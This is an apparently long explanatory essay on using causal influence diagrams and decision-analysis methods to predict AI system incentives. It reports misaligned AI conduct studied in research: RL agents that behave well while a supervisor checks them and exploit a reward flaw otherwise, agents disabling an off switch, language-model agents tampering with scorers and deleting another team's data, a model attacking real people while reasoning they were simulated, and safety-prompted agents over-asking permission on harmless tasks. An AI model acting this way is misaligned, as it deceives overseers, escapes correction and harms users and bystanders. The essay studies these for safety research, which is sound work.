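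Alex Turner raised the third possibility in a comment on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Turner pointed out that the oracle's output might affect the physical system that computes the score. The reply was that the risk seems much smaller if the answer stays in a memory buffer until a simple program compares it with a result that people obtained independently. It is hard to put a credible number on this arrow. An 80% success rate against a simple program may sound implausible, but much less so if the oracle is highly capable and can test its attempts during training.

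### How decision analysts vary the numbers

Decision analysts use similar methods when they advise people. In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies one number and records how the result changes. A threshold analysis finds the values at which the best decision changes. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) describes earlier methods for finding the interval in which the current strategy stays optimal.

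They also explain Ronald Howard's distinction between open-loop analysis, which keeps the strategy fixed while a number varies, and closed-loop analysis, which works out the best strategy again each time. Open-loop analysis takes less computation, but it would be misleading for the oracle. If the answer stays at "survive", its accuracy is 0.80 at every value of *e*, so the leak appears not to matter. In closed-loop analysis, accuracy stays at 0.80 until *e* = 0.80, then rises to 0.95 as the system switches to "fail". A modeller predicting the behaviour of a trained system needs the closed-loop version, because training can find the new strategy.

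Varying one number at a time can also miss a problem that appears only when two numbers change together. Suppose the modeller's best estimates are a leak probability of 0.10, which could be as high as 0.50, and a survival probability of 0.80, which could be as low as 0.60.

| Leak probability | Survival probability | "Survive" is right | "Fail" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.275 |
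| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.575 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.455 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.675 |

The answer stays the same when either number changes alone, but changing both makes "fail" better. The modeller can find this with a joint sensitivity analysis, which varies the numbers together. The modeller also has to ask whether the two extremes are likely to coincide. They might if, for instance, staff were more tempted to pass on hidden answers about firms in trouble.

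The value of information depends on the size of an uncertainty and on its consequences. Suppose developers gain 1 from using the oracle if it answers honestly, and lose 10 if it predicts failure in order to bring it about. They think *e* has a 95% chance of being 0.10 and a 5% chance of being 0.90. Using the system is worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on average, and not using it is worth 0. If they could learn *e* before deciding, they would use the system only when *e* was 0.10, for an average of 0.95. The information is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which is the most they should pay for an audit of the leak.

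If the alternative to 0.10 were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the audit would be worth nothing. Both values are below the threshold, so colleagues who disagreed about which was right could still agree on what the oracle would do. As Bhattacharjya and Shachter note, information is valuable only when it can affect the decision-maker's choice.

### Why varying the numbers cannot reveal a missing variable

All these methods keep the graph fixed, so they can't reveal an incentive that the graph wrongly rules out. In the earlier grade predictor example, leaving out family wealth hid the value of observing race in addition to the school. Without wealth in the graph, that value is zero for every choice of probabilities. A modeller who varied the probabilities would therefore find a result that looked robust but followed from the missing variable.

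A missing variable can also make a number look fixed when it isn't. In the discussion of Turner's objection, another commenter imagined several groups that each use a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. Each group hides some of its answers, but the others keep publishing theirs.

Suppose the firm with an 80% chance of survival has two such oracles. Each hides its answer on a random 10% of occasions, independently of the other, and investors react to a prediction of failure from either one. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, investors still read the second's 90% of the time. If the second predicts failure, the firm then fails with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875, so the first oracle does best to predict failure too. The same calculation applies to the second, so both can go on predicting failure even though investors never see a hidden answer. Both predicting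 survival is also stable, because each is then right 80% of the time.

A model with only one oracle would show the bad outcome as a survival probability of 0.125, which a modeller would probably take as a fact about the firm. Adding the second oracle shows that the number depends on what the two systems have learned to predict. It also suggests a remedy, which is for both groups to hide their answers on the same occasions. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of a similar problem if someone responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise says that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends partly on how it interacts with others.

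### Comparing and averaging several graphs

If several graphs are plausible, the simplest approach is to analyse each one. Everitt and colleagues say in their 2019 paper that incentive analysis is simple enough to repeat for a number of possible structures. If none of the graphs admits an incentive, the modeller doesn't need to know which graph is right. If only some do, the modeller can either plan for the worst case or weight the graphs by how plausible they are.

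*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) offers both options for a different problem: recommending what a person could change to get a better result from an automated decision. Its method fits a causal model to every graph that implies the same set of independences. A fully robust recommendation has to work under all of these models, while a weighted version relaxes this requirement.

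The statistician David Draper argued in 1995 that analysts who choose one model and treat it as known understate their uncertainty. Bayesian model averaging addresses this by giving each model a probability and combining their predictions. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) applies this method to causal graphs. In Kaptein's example, people who attend a job training programme are more likely to find work. The training may help them get jobs, or people with better job prospects may be more likely to attend.

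Suppose trainees' employment rate is 20 percentage points higher than non-trainees', and that expanding the programme is worthwhile only if training raises employment by at least 15 points. If the first explanation has a probability of 60%, an analyst who picks the likelier graph will expand the programme. Averaging over both graphs gives an expected effect of 0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 0 = 12 points, which is below the 15 needed. Kaptein finds that averaging helps when there is real doubt about the structure, the effects differ substantially between structures, and the losses are sensitive enough to the size of the effect.

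Incentive analysis needs extra care when the modeller is unsure which graph is right, because the agent may have learned this in the real environment. Suppose a modeller assigns 90% probability to a graph in which the oracle's hidden answers never leak, and 10% to one in which they leak 90% of the time. The average leak probability is 9%. Using this average in the calculation for the firm with an 80% chance of survival makes "survive" the best answer, and the system appears safe.

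But an oracle trained where answers usually leak would learn to predict failure. The modeller should therefore find the optimal policy in each graph before averaging. This gives a 10% chance that the oracle will predict failure. If people read the answer, the firm's overall chance of failing is then 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 27.5%. Averaging the graphs first would be right for a system that had the same uncertainty as the modeller and could not resolve it.

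The weights are often hard to justify. Data can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same probabilities, such as the grade predictor and a version with the arrow between race and high school reversed. Such graphs can admit different incentives, so the weights have to come from other knowledge.

Identifying a graph up to this kind of equivalence may take a lot of data, even when it is possible in principle. Olko and colleagues generated 90 datasets from graphs with five variables and used neural networks to score every possible graph. They recovered the right structure in 34 cases with 2,500 observations, and in only 35 with 8,000. On average, almost a quarter of the arrows were wrong.

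Averaging also covers only the graphs on the list. Kaptein's analysis assumes that one of the two explanations for the job figures is true. If motivated people are more likely both to attend training and to find work, training might have no effect. Averaging the two original graphs would then overestimate the benefit unless the first graph had a weight of zero. Averaging over arrows doesn't help when a label is wrong, as in the actor-critic example, where the correct and incorrect diagrams had the same arrows.

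## Checking the predicted incentive against a trained system

To predict behaviour from a causal influence diagram (CID), a modeller has to assume that the system chooses an optimal policy and that it takes the world to be as the diagram describes. If either assumption is false, the system may not act as predicted, even if every arrow and probability is right.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents assumes that agents learn of any change in a mechanism and respond optimally. The first assumption fails for a mouse that doesn't know someone has moved the cheese. The mouse will go to the old place, however much it wants the cheese.

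No trained system is perfectly optimal. The usual defence of the first assumption is that systems get closer to optimal as they become more capable, so the diagram shows where training leads. This defence works only if the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards more reward in the environment the diagram describes, and some common algorithms don't.

### Agents whose actions a supervisor can override

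*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents that choose one action but may end up performing another, for example because a supervisor steps in. The paper adds an override rule to the standard Markov decision process, *P*(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent has policy π. The rule depends on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states.

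In their main experiment, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. It gets its choice 90% of the time and the other setting otherwise. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort:

| Setting | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

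Langlois and Everitt compared four learning algorithms:

- Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming that the agent will perform the highest-valued action at the next step.
- Virtual Sarsa makes similar estimates, but draws the next action from the agent's current policy and ignores any override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually takes place, including any override.
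- UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and favours those that earn more reward in total.

They trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column below follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of landing in the other setting.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
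|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| (Intended behaviour) | reality | complete | complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning ignores the supervisor because it records an override as the agent aborting. When the supervisor steps in, the resulting reward of −3 lowers the estimate for aborting. The estimate for exploiting the flaw comes only from the occasions when the exploit went ahead, so the algorithm never learns that trying to exploit the flaw leads to an override.

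Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for one at the current step. It avoids reality because it expects to end up aborting there, but if it does enter reality, it tries to exploit the flaw. The evolution strategy accounts for both kinds of override. It behaves well in simulation, where the supervisor is checking, but exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn". They suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious.

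### Training that lowers the reward

These results count against the defence that agents approach optimal behaviour as their ability grows. Because of how the program broke ties, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with the intended behaviour and earned close to 2. Training then moved all three to policies that earned less. The evolution strategy found the best policy, but needed orders of magnitude more data.

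Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever overrode the agent, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state. More training therefore brings these algorithms closer to the optimum for an environment without overrides, rather than for the one they are trained in. A modeller can still reason from the policy an algorithm converges to, but has to work out which environment that policy is optimal for.

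Ignoring overrides can be safe or harmful. In one grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves override most of its choices. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

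Designers could change the second result by recording the data differently. If the program logged the move the drunken agent chose instead of the one it made, Q-learning would treat the stumbling as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky. This is not possible for every override, since some depend on more than the agent's choice at that step.

Earlier researchers had suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm was on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so that distinction does not predict the result. The two versions of Sarsa also show that a modeller can't classify a system as TI-considering or TI-ignoring from its algorithm's name.

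A further experiment included REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward. The agent chose between options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override rule favoured whichever options the agent's policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy earned 0.55 on average, the other three algorithms −0.46, and REINFORCE −0.54. Choosing at random would have earned 0. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. This gap matters because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

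### A diagram of what the algorithm optimises

Langlois and Everitt draw their diagrams to show the causal structure that an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure of its environment:

```
Evolution strategy
    policy → action → state → reward
    override rule → action
    information link: override rule → policy

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa
    policy → action → state → reward
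    information link: override rule → policy
```

In the first diagram, the override rule affects what happens under a given policy, so knowing the rule is useful and the graph admits a response incentive on it. In the second, the rule affects the reward only through the policy, so the graph admits no response incentive, and the trained policies did ignore the supervisor. No complete diagram of this kind exists for empirical Sarsa, because its equations sometimes have no solution.

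The experiments support these diagrams, but the evidence for using the second one to model Q-learning came from the mathematics of its update rule. A modeller who looked only at the environment would have drawn the first diagram for every algorithm.

In the correction described earlier, Kenton and colleagues turn the policy in these diagrams into a mechanism and draw an arrow to it from the override's mechanism. They justify this arrow by saying that ignoring the override would generally be suboptimal.

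The optimality assumption matters here too. If an experimenter changed the override rule and retrained a Q-learning agent, its policy would stay the same, so a diagram of that agent should not include the arrow between the mechanisms.

The diagram for the main experiment also needs an arrow in the opposite direction, from the agent's policy to the mechanism of the override, because the supervisor runs the policy to decide whether to intervene. The mechanism of the override is not a decision rule, so this arrow breaks Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting graphical incentive analysis. The evolution strategy's deception exploits the override's dependence on the policy.

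### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A modeller can also start from a system's behaviour and ask whether a proposed goal explains it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues define a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It allows for imperfect agents, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
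2. For every level of expected utility that some policy can attain, find the most random policy that attains it. These policies stand for agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence.
3. Take the policy from this set that best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than a uniform guess.

In symbols,

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*D* | observations) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

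Here π is the system's actual policy, the expectation is taken under π, and π′ ranges over the policies from step 2. The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, each with *n* options. For a single decision, π′ gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks better options.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, so the score, using natural logarithms, is

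0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG treats avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as pursuing it.

If the utility function is unknown, the modeller can name the variables it might depend on and search for the function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction.

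A system can score low for a variable even when there is an instrumental control incentive on it. In the fitness-tracker example, the system recommends a high calorie intake when the step count is high and a low intake when it is low. It scores 0.69 for fitness but 0 for body weight, even though the model has an instrumental control incentive on body weight. The body weight score is 0 because no preference about body weight alone would explain why the system makes some users heavier and others lighter.

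MacDermott and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a set of variables d-separates the decisions from the target. The score for that set is then at least as high as the score for the target. Body weight alone leaves open the path from calorie intake to fitness through the step count and physical activity. Body weight and physical activity together block every path, so the system scores 0.69 for the pair. To check a predicted incentive, a modeller should therefore measure the variable together with the circumstances that determine which of its values is useful.

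"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The first experiment used policies that acted randomly on a proportion of steps.

| Random steps | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
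| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But even when only 10% of steps are random, the true reward predicts the behaviour much less well than another utility function does. One likely reason is that these policies make disastrous mistakes as often as harmless ones, while the policies in step 2 rarely make disastrous ones. A modeller who has the system's goal right can therefore still get a low score if the system errs in an unexpected way.

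The second experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal area. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall this way: more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. With one goal square, the search over utility functions reached only 34.3 on average. A perfect search should have reached at least 37.8, but theirs guarantees only a lower bound.

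To use the method, the modeller has to be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough. This may take too much computation for large systems. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

### Language models facing the same tasks

A diagram of a task and its scoring is the same whichever language model attempts the task, but capable models can behave very differently, so that structure alone does not determine behaviour. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the AI security company Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%, as Faisal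 (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

Cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Astra cheated least, although it is one of the strongest public models. If every model were trying to maximise its score on the task and they differed only in ability, the strongest models should find the most shortcuts. It is more plausible that training gave the models different objectives, for instance by penalising some of them for cheating on other tasks. The task diagram would then have the right arrows but the wrong utility node, and a modeller would need to know how developers trained each model to correct that node.

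Describing a reward in a prompt may not create a utility node either. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two language models 240 times on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Framing the task in terms of incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that allocated resources such as computing effort raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That improvement may reflect greater ability, so it is weak evidence that the models were responding to an incentive.

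### When the agent has a different picture

A language model may also represent its situation differently from the way the modeller does. For example, it may assign some probability to being in a test, while the modeller has drawn the test as ordinary use and left that possibility out of the diagram.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

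Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer showed how to represent such differences in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2008). Each node in their network is an influence diagram representing one agent's model of the situation. That model can refer to further models that the agent attributes to others. The modeller can find the best policy under the agent's own model, then put that policy into the diagram of the real situation to see what happens. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) presents a related approach for agents that disagree about the game they are playing and about one another's beliefs. Its running example is an AI system being evaluated.

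Suppose a system gains 1 by finishing its task through a cyberattack but loses 10 if the attack harms real people.

```
Modeller's diagram
    attack → harm to real people → utility
    attack → task finished → utility

Agent's diagram
    the same arrows, plus
    people are real or simulated → harm to real people
```

If the people are certainly real, attacking is worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the modeller predicts the system will not attack. If the system thinks there is a 95% chance they are simulated, attacking is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it attacks. The prediction changes when this probability passes 90%, although the objective is the same in both diagrams.

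A modeller who can choose the agent's beliefs after seeing its behaviour can explain almost any behaviour. For example, the Q-learning agent can be described either as an optimal agent that believes nobody will override it or as a suboptimal agent with no such belief. To test an explanation based on beliefs, the modeller needs other evidence of what the agent believes.

For language models, one source of evidence is the reasoning they write down, but this can be misleading. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications, which fits the agent's diagram above. But it also frequently attacked in situations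 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

A mistaken belief therefore can't explain all the attacks, unless the model's answers to direct questions don't reliably reflect the beliefs it acts on. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

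Developers can try to supply an agent's picture of its situation instead of inferring it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language models draw a CID of each task, consult it before acting and revise it as they learned more. On a test of harmful code, an agent based on the older model GPT-4o refused 47% of tasks with this method, compared with 31% with a standard safety prompt and 18% with a basic one. On some phone-based tests, the method made agents less useful on harmless tasks, partly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

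The prompts also told the models to consider how to act more safely, so the diagrams may not explain all of the improvement. Hahm and colleagues used the diagrams to change the models' behaviour but did not test whether the diagrams predicted it. A direct test would derive an incentive from a diagram before training, then remove the path that creates it and retrain the system to see whether its behaviour changed.

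## Deciding when the model is good enough

A modeller could keep checking a diagram indefinitely, because there is always another variable to add, another arrow to put back or another training run to try. Decision analysts have the same difficulty when they advise people, and one of them, Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics, proposed a rule for when to stop.

In *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984), Phillips defines a requisite decision model as one whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. (The term is unrelated to the requisite observations of the graphical tests.) Specialists build the model with the "problem owners", who have to deal with the problem. If an early result makes the owners uneasy, the group looks for what the model lacks or what the owners had misjudged. Varying the inputs prompts further ideas, and the model is requisite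 when no new intuitions arise.

Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, adds a second criterion, that the accountable decision maker no longer feels uneasy about what to do. The idea came from a client, Robb Wilmot, who ran the British computer company ICL and had £200 million to spend on developing alternatives to mainframes. A few days after a group of colleagues had built a model with Phillips, Wilmot came back to try different judgements on it. He suddenly told Phillips to close the computer because he knew what to do, but Phillips never learned what he decided.

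Either criterion can be met without the other. A group may run out of ideas while the person in charge is still worried, or that person may feel satisfied while others still have objections.

### A board that rejected a safer product

Phillips's first published case study, *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), concerns a medium-sized British manufacturer. Its best-selling product brought in 70% of its revenue but had nearly killed a user, and the managing director feared that the government would ban it. A safer design was available, but it used conventional technology and might lose sales to rivals that used microchips. The board heard presentations for 11 months and rejected any change.

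Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and drew a decision tree. It began with the choice between the two designs, followed by uncertain events such as when the rival technology would become a threat and when the company's own new technology would be ready. The managing director saw a draft and remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, so Phillips added a possible bad launch to the new product's side of the tree. The final tree had 20 paths for the new product and 30 for the old.

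At the next board meeting, the tree favoured the new product. Directors disputed the probabilities and the financial figures, and a computer recalculated the result each time. They tried more and more pessimistic assumptions, but the old product came out ahead only when they combined three changes, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new product at the same meeting.

The directors agreed on the decision but not on the inputs. To see how this can happen, suppose the new product is worth £6 million more than the old one, and each of three pessimistic changes, A, B and C, would reduce its lead by £2.5 million.

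| Who believes it | Changes | Lead of the new product |
|---|---|---|
| First director | A and B | £1 million |
| Second director | B and C | £1 million |
| Third director | A and C | £1 million |
| Nobody | A, B and C | −£1.5 million |

All three directors prefer the new product. Yet two of the three believe each change, so if the board decided each input by majority vote, it would adopt all three changes and keep the old product. The analyst therefore has to test each person's beliefs as a set.

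### Checking the logic, the critics and the outcomes

Phillips's rule is one of several ways to judge a model. In *Model Transparency and Validation*, guidance for people who build models of health care, Eddy and colleagues (2012) list five:

- face validity: experts examine the structure, data, assumptions and results;
- verification: someone checks that the program calculates what it should;
- cross validity: modellers compare different models of the same problem;
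- external validity: they compare the results with what has happened in the real world;
- predictive validity: they make forecasts and wait to see whether events match.

Eddy and colleagues consider the last two the strongest.

The easiest part of judging a causal influence diagram (CID) is checking its logic, because software can find a cycle or probabilities that don't add up to 1. But a consistent model may still address the wrong problem. *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* discusses the criticism that breaking a problem into parts and recombining them can distort it or push out considerations that are hard to state precisely.

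People who disagree with a model are better placed to notice this. Phillips once helped a healthcare company compare imaging agents, which make MRI scans clearer. The experts could not agree on how much weight to give each benefit and harm, because it depended on the patient. Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient, and they agreed on a set of weights. He was ready to stop there, but the experts objected that the model would not fit many of their patients. Phillips had carried over the idea of a typical patient from work for drug regulators, who decide for whole populations, whereas radiologists choose for one person at a time. The group eventually described eight types of patient and gave each its own weights.

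However, critics can only raise objections that occur to them. In the earlier grade predictor example, reviewers who all overlooked family wealth would have approved the diagram. Comparing two models would not have helped either if both left it out.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a decision was good, even though outcomes do not depend on anyone's imagination. A person who bets at even odds that a die will not land on six has chosen well, even if it lands on six. According to a chapter from the National Academies, better decisions produce better outcomes only over the long run, which makes it easy to fall for a method that merely looks convincing. The manufacturer's board could not launch the new product and also see what would have happened if it had kept the old one.

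In a chapter of *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Kugler, Smith and colleagues, 2008), Robert Clemen calls a decision-making method strongly effective if it helps people achieve their objectives in the long run. A method is weakly effective if it leads to options that suitable judges prefer before anyone has experienced the consequences. Clemen found almost no research comparing the strong effectiveness of decision analysis with that of other methods. He proposed trials like those for drugs, in which researchers would randomly assign patients with the same condition to different ways of choosing a treatment, then follow their health.

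It is easier to measure what happens during the analysis. *How Effective Are Decision Analyses?* (Schilling, Oeser and Schaub, 2007) distinguishes the quality of the process, the quality of the model's results and the long-term consequences. The two measures it tests in six organisational projects cover only the process and the results. One compares group members' preferences before and after the analysis to see how much they have converged.

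### When a group is satisfied with a wrong model

Phillips's criteria both describe people's states of mind, so a group could meet them with a bad model. In *Analysis Placebos* (2009), Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson raise this objection to decision methods in general. They compare some popular methods to brandy, which makes a freezing climber feel warmer but lose heat faster.

Hubbard and Samuelson's best evidence is a 2007 experiment in which teams chose applicants for college admission and the researchers already knew which choices were best. Teams that used the analytic hierarchy process, a popular way of weighing several criteria, chose no better than the others, and in some cases worse, but were more satisfied with the result. Hubbard and Samuelson also cite research in which people who gathered more information kept growing more confident after their decisions had begun to get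 worse.

*Clinical Decision Analysis* (Fischhoff, 1980) raises this worry by comparing decision analysis to psychotherapy. Both grew quickly because they had a coherent theory and anecdotes about clients who had benefited, and psychotherapists then had to find out whether their treatments worked.

*A theory of requisite decision models* anticipates part of the objection. Phillips expects a model to be more adequate if the problem owners hold a variety of views, the group makes good use of adversarial argument, and the specialist is neutral. The 1982 case met the first two conditions. Its tree held up under criticism from a board that had rejected its conclusion for 11 months, which is better evidence that the model was adequate than approval from people who had wanted that conclusion all along.

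A defender can also reply that a requisite model only has to support a choice. Errors that leave the best option unchanged do no harm, and the directors found out how large the errors would have to be to change it. Hubbard and Samuelson accept that some techniques improve judgement, such as splitting a very uncertain quantity into parts and training experts to estimate probabilities. An analyst can therefore prefer methods that have passed a test.

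These replies reduce but don't eliminate the risk that a satisfied group is wrong. The directors could vary only what was in the tree, and the tree included the risk of a troubled launch because the managing director happened to remember one. If no new intuitions come up, the model may be sufficient, or the people in the room may have nothing more to offer. The group therefore has reason to stop for now, and to reopen the question if someone new objects.

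### The system is not the client

In decision analysis, the decision maker supplies the aims and many of the beliefs. If a director says that avoiding injuries matters more than profit, the model should reflect that, and the director's agreement is good evidence that it does. But the utility node in a CID is a hypothesis about a trained system, so engineers' agreement on it is weak evidence that it is correct.

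Modellers can question a language model, but they can't treat its answers the way they would treat a client's. The simulations with Mythos 5 showed that a model's answers may not match its behaviour.

The problem owner is whoever must decide whether to train, deploy or redesign the system. This could be a developer, a customer or a regulator. Incentive analysis therefore involves two models, one of which supplies an input to the other:

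```
Owner's model
    deploy or redesign → system's behaviour → effect on users → value to the owner

Agent's model (the CID), used to predict the system's behaviour
    posts → influenced opinions → clicks
```

Phillips's criteria fit the owner's model well because the owner can say how bad it would be to shift users' opinions and when the analysis has answered the question. The agent's model needs different evidence, from the training code, experiments and retraining.

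Unease about a result can still help correct the model of the agent, as Paul Christiano's objection to the actor-critic diagram shows. But this works only when people's intuitions are sound, and researchers' expectations about on-policy and off-policy algorithms turned out to be wrong.

The second criterion is riskier when the owner wants a particular answer. A company that has spent months on a system may be relieved to hear that the system has no incentive to manipulate anyone, and the users who would suffer from a mistake rarely take part in the decision. The manufacturer's analysis had to persuade people who opposed its conclusion. An incentive analysis needs a similar opponent, such as an outside reviewer who would be glad to find a path missing from the diagram.

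### Sufficient for one choice and not for another

A 2007 US National Research Council report, quoted in *An Adequacy-for-Purpose View*, describes model evaluation as deciding "whether and when a model is suitable for its intended purpose". Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, likewise objects to judging simulations by how closely they match past data, regardless of their use. Weil would judge a model by how valuable its information is to a decision maker, which varies by situation.

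*From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) gives an example of how reusing a model can go wrong. An airline has to replace or repair an engine after a report of smoke. The influence diagram includes the chance that the aircraft will be available for its next flight, given the type of fault and the choice of remedy. That chance also depends on the time until departure, the spare parts at the airport and the other demands on the crew. These are constant for one flight, so the modeller can build them into the probabilities without drawing them. On another flight they may differ, and the user could not tell from the diagram that the probabilities depend on them.

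The diagram of a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has a similar hidden condition, because the verdict depends on how the developers trained the click model. Whether the published diagrams are requisite depends on what the owner has to decide:

| Owner's choice | Are the diagrams sufficient? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to investigate a design that rewards actual clicks | Yes, because the path through users' opinions is reason enough | Nothing |
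| Whether to deploy the design that rewards predicted clicks | No | How the developers trained the click model, and whether posts change opinions by accident |
| Whether to pay for a further redesign | No | How likely and how serious the harm is, compared with the cost |

Suppose a redesign would cost 2 and prevent a harm of 10. It is worthwhile if the chance of harm without it is above 20%. A graph that admits an incentive doesn't show how likely the harm is. If the redesign cost nothing and created no new risks, the graph alone would be enough for the owner to go ahead.

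The owner also has to treat disagreement among reviewers differently from disagreement on the manufacturer's board. Suppose the harm requires a path of three disputed arrows, and each of three reviewers accepts a different pair. No reviewer believes in the whole path, just as no director believed all three changes. But the directors were the owners and could each act on their own beliefs, whereas the reviewers are advisers and any of them may be wrong. If the owner gives each arrow a two-thirds chance of existing, based on the split, and treats the arrows as independent, the path exists with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If the path would certainly lead to the harm, the owner should pay for the redesign.

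Adding detail does not always make a model more useful for a decision. Buede (1979), in *Decision Analysis*, describes a model of the US energy system with about 2,700 component processes. Analysts used it to advise the government on synthetic fuels, but the best option depended heavily on which of several plausible scenarios they assumed, and the model was too cumbersome to use for exploring those scenarios. They merged its regions and products and put the simpler version into a decision tree.

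### Making an argument explicit

Tom Everitt sets a different standard for CIDs. In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, he wrote that their main value is to make informal, philosophical arguments crisp by stating the assumptions and inferences in a simple formal language. Buede reported a similar view among decision analysts in the 1970s. Most were finding that decisions improved more from the insight people gained by taking part in the analysis than from the numbers.

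A diagram can meet Everitt's standard and still support a wrong conclusion. The recommender diagram did so under one reading of how the developers trained the click model. Kenton and colleagues could point to the step that depended on this reading because the argument was drawn as a graph. That step would have been harder to find in a paragraph claiming that predicted clicks are safer than real ones.

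Everitt's standard suits a researcher who wants to explain how one design differs from another. For that purpose, the model is good enough once readers can see and dispute every assumption. A developer who relies on a missing arrow when releasing a product needs evidence that the influence is absent or too weak to matter. A diagram can work well as an explanation even if nobody has gathered that evidence.

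### Reviewing a published diagram

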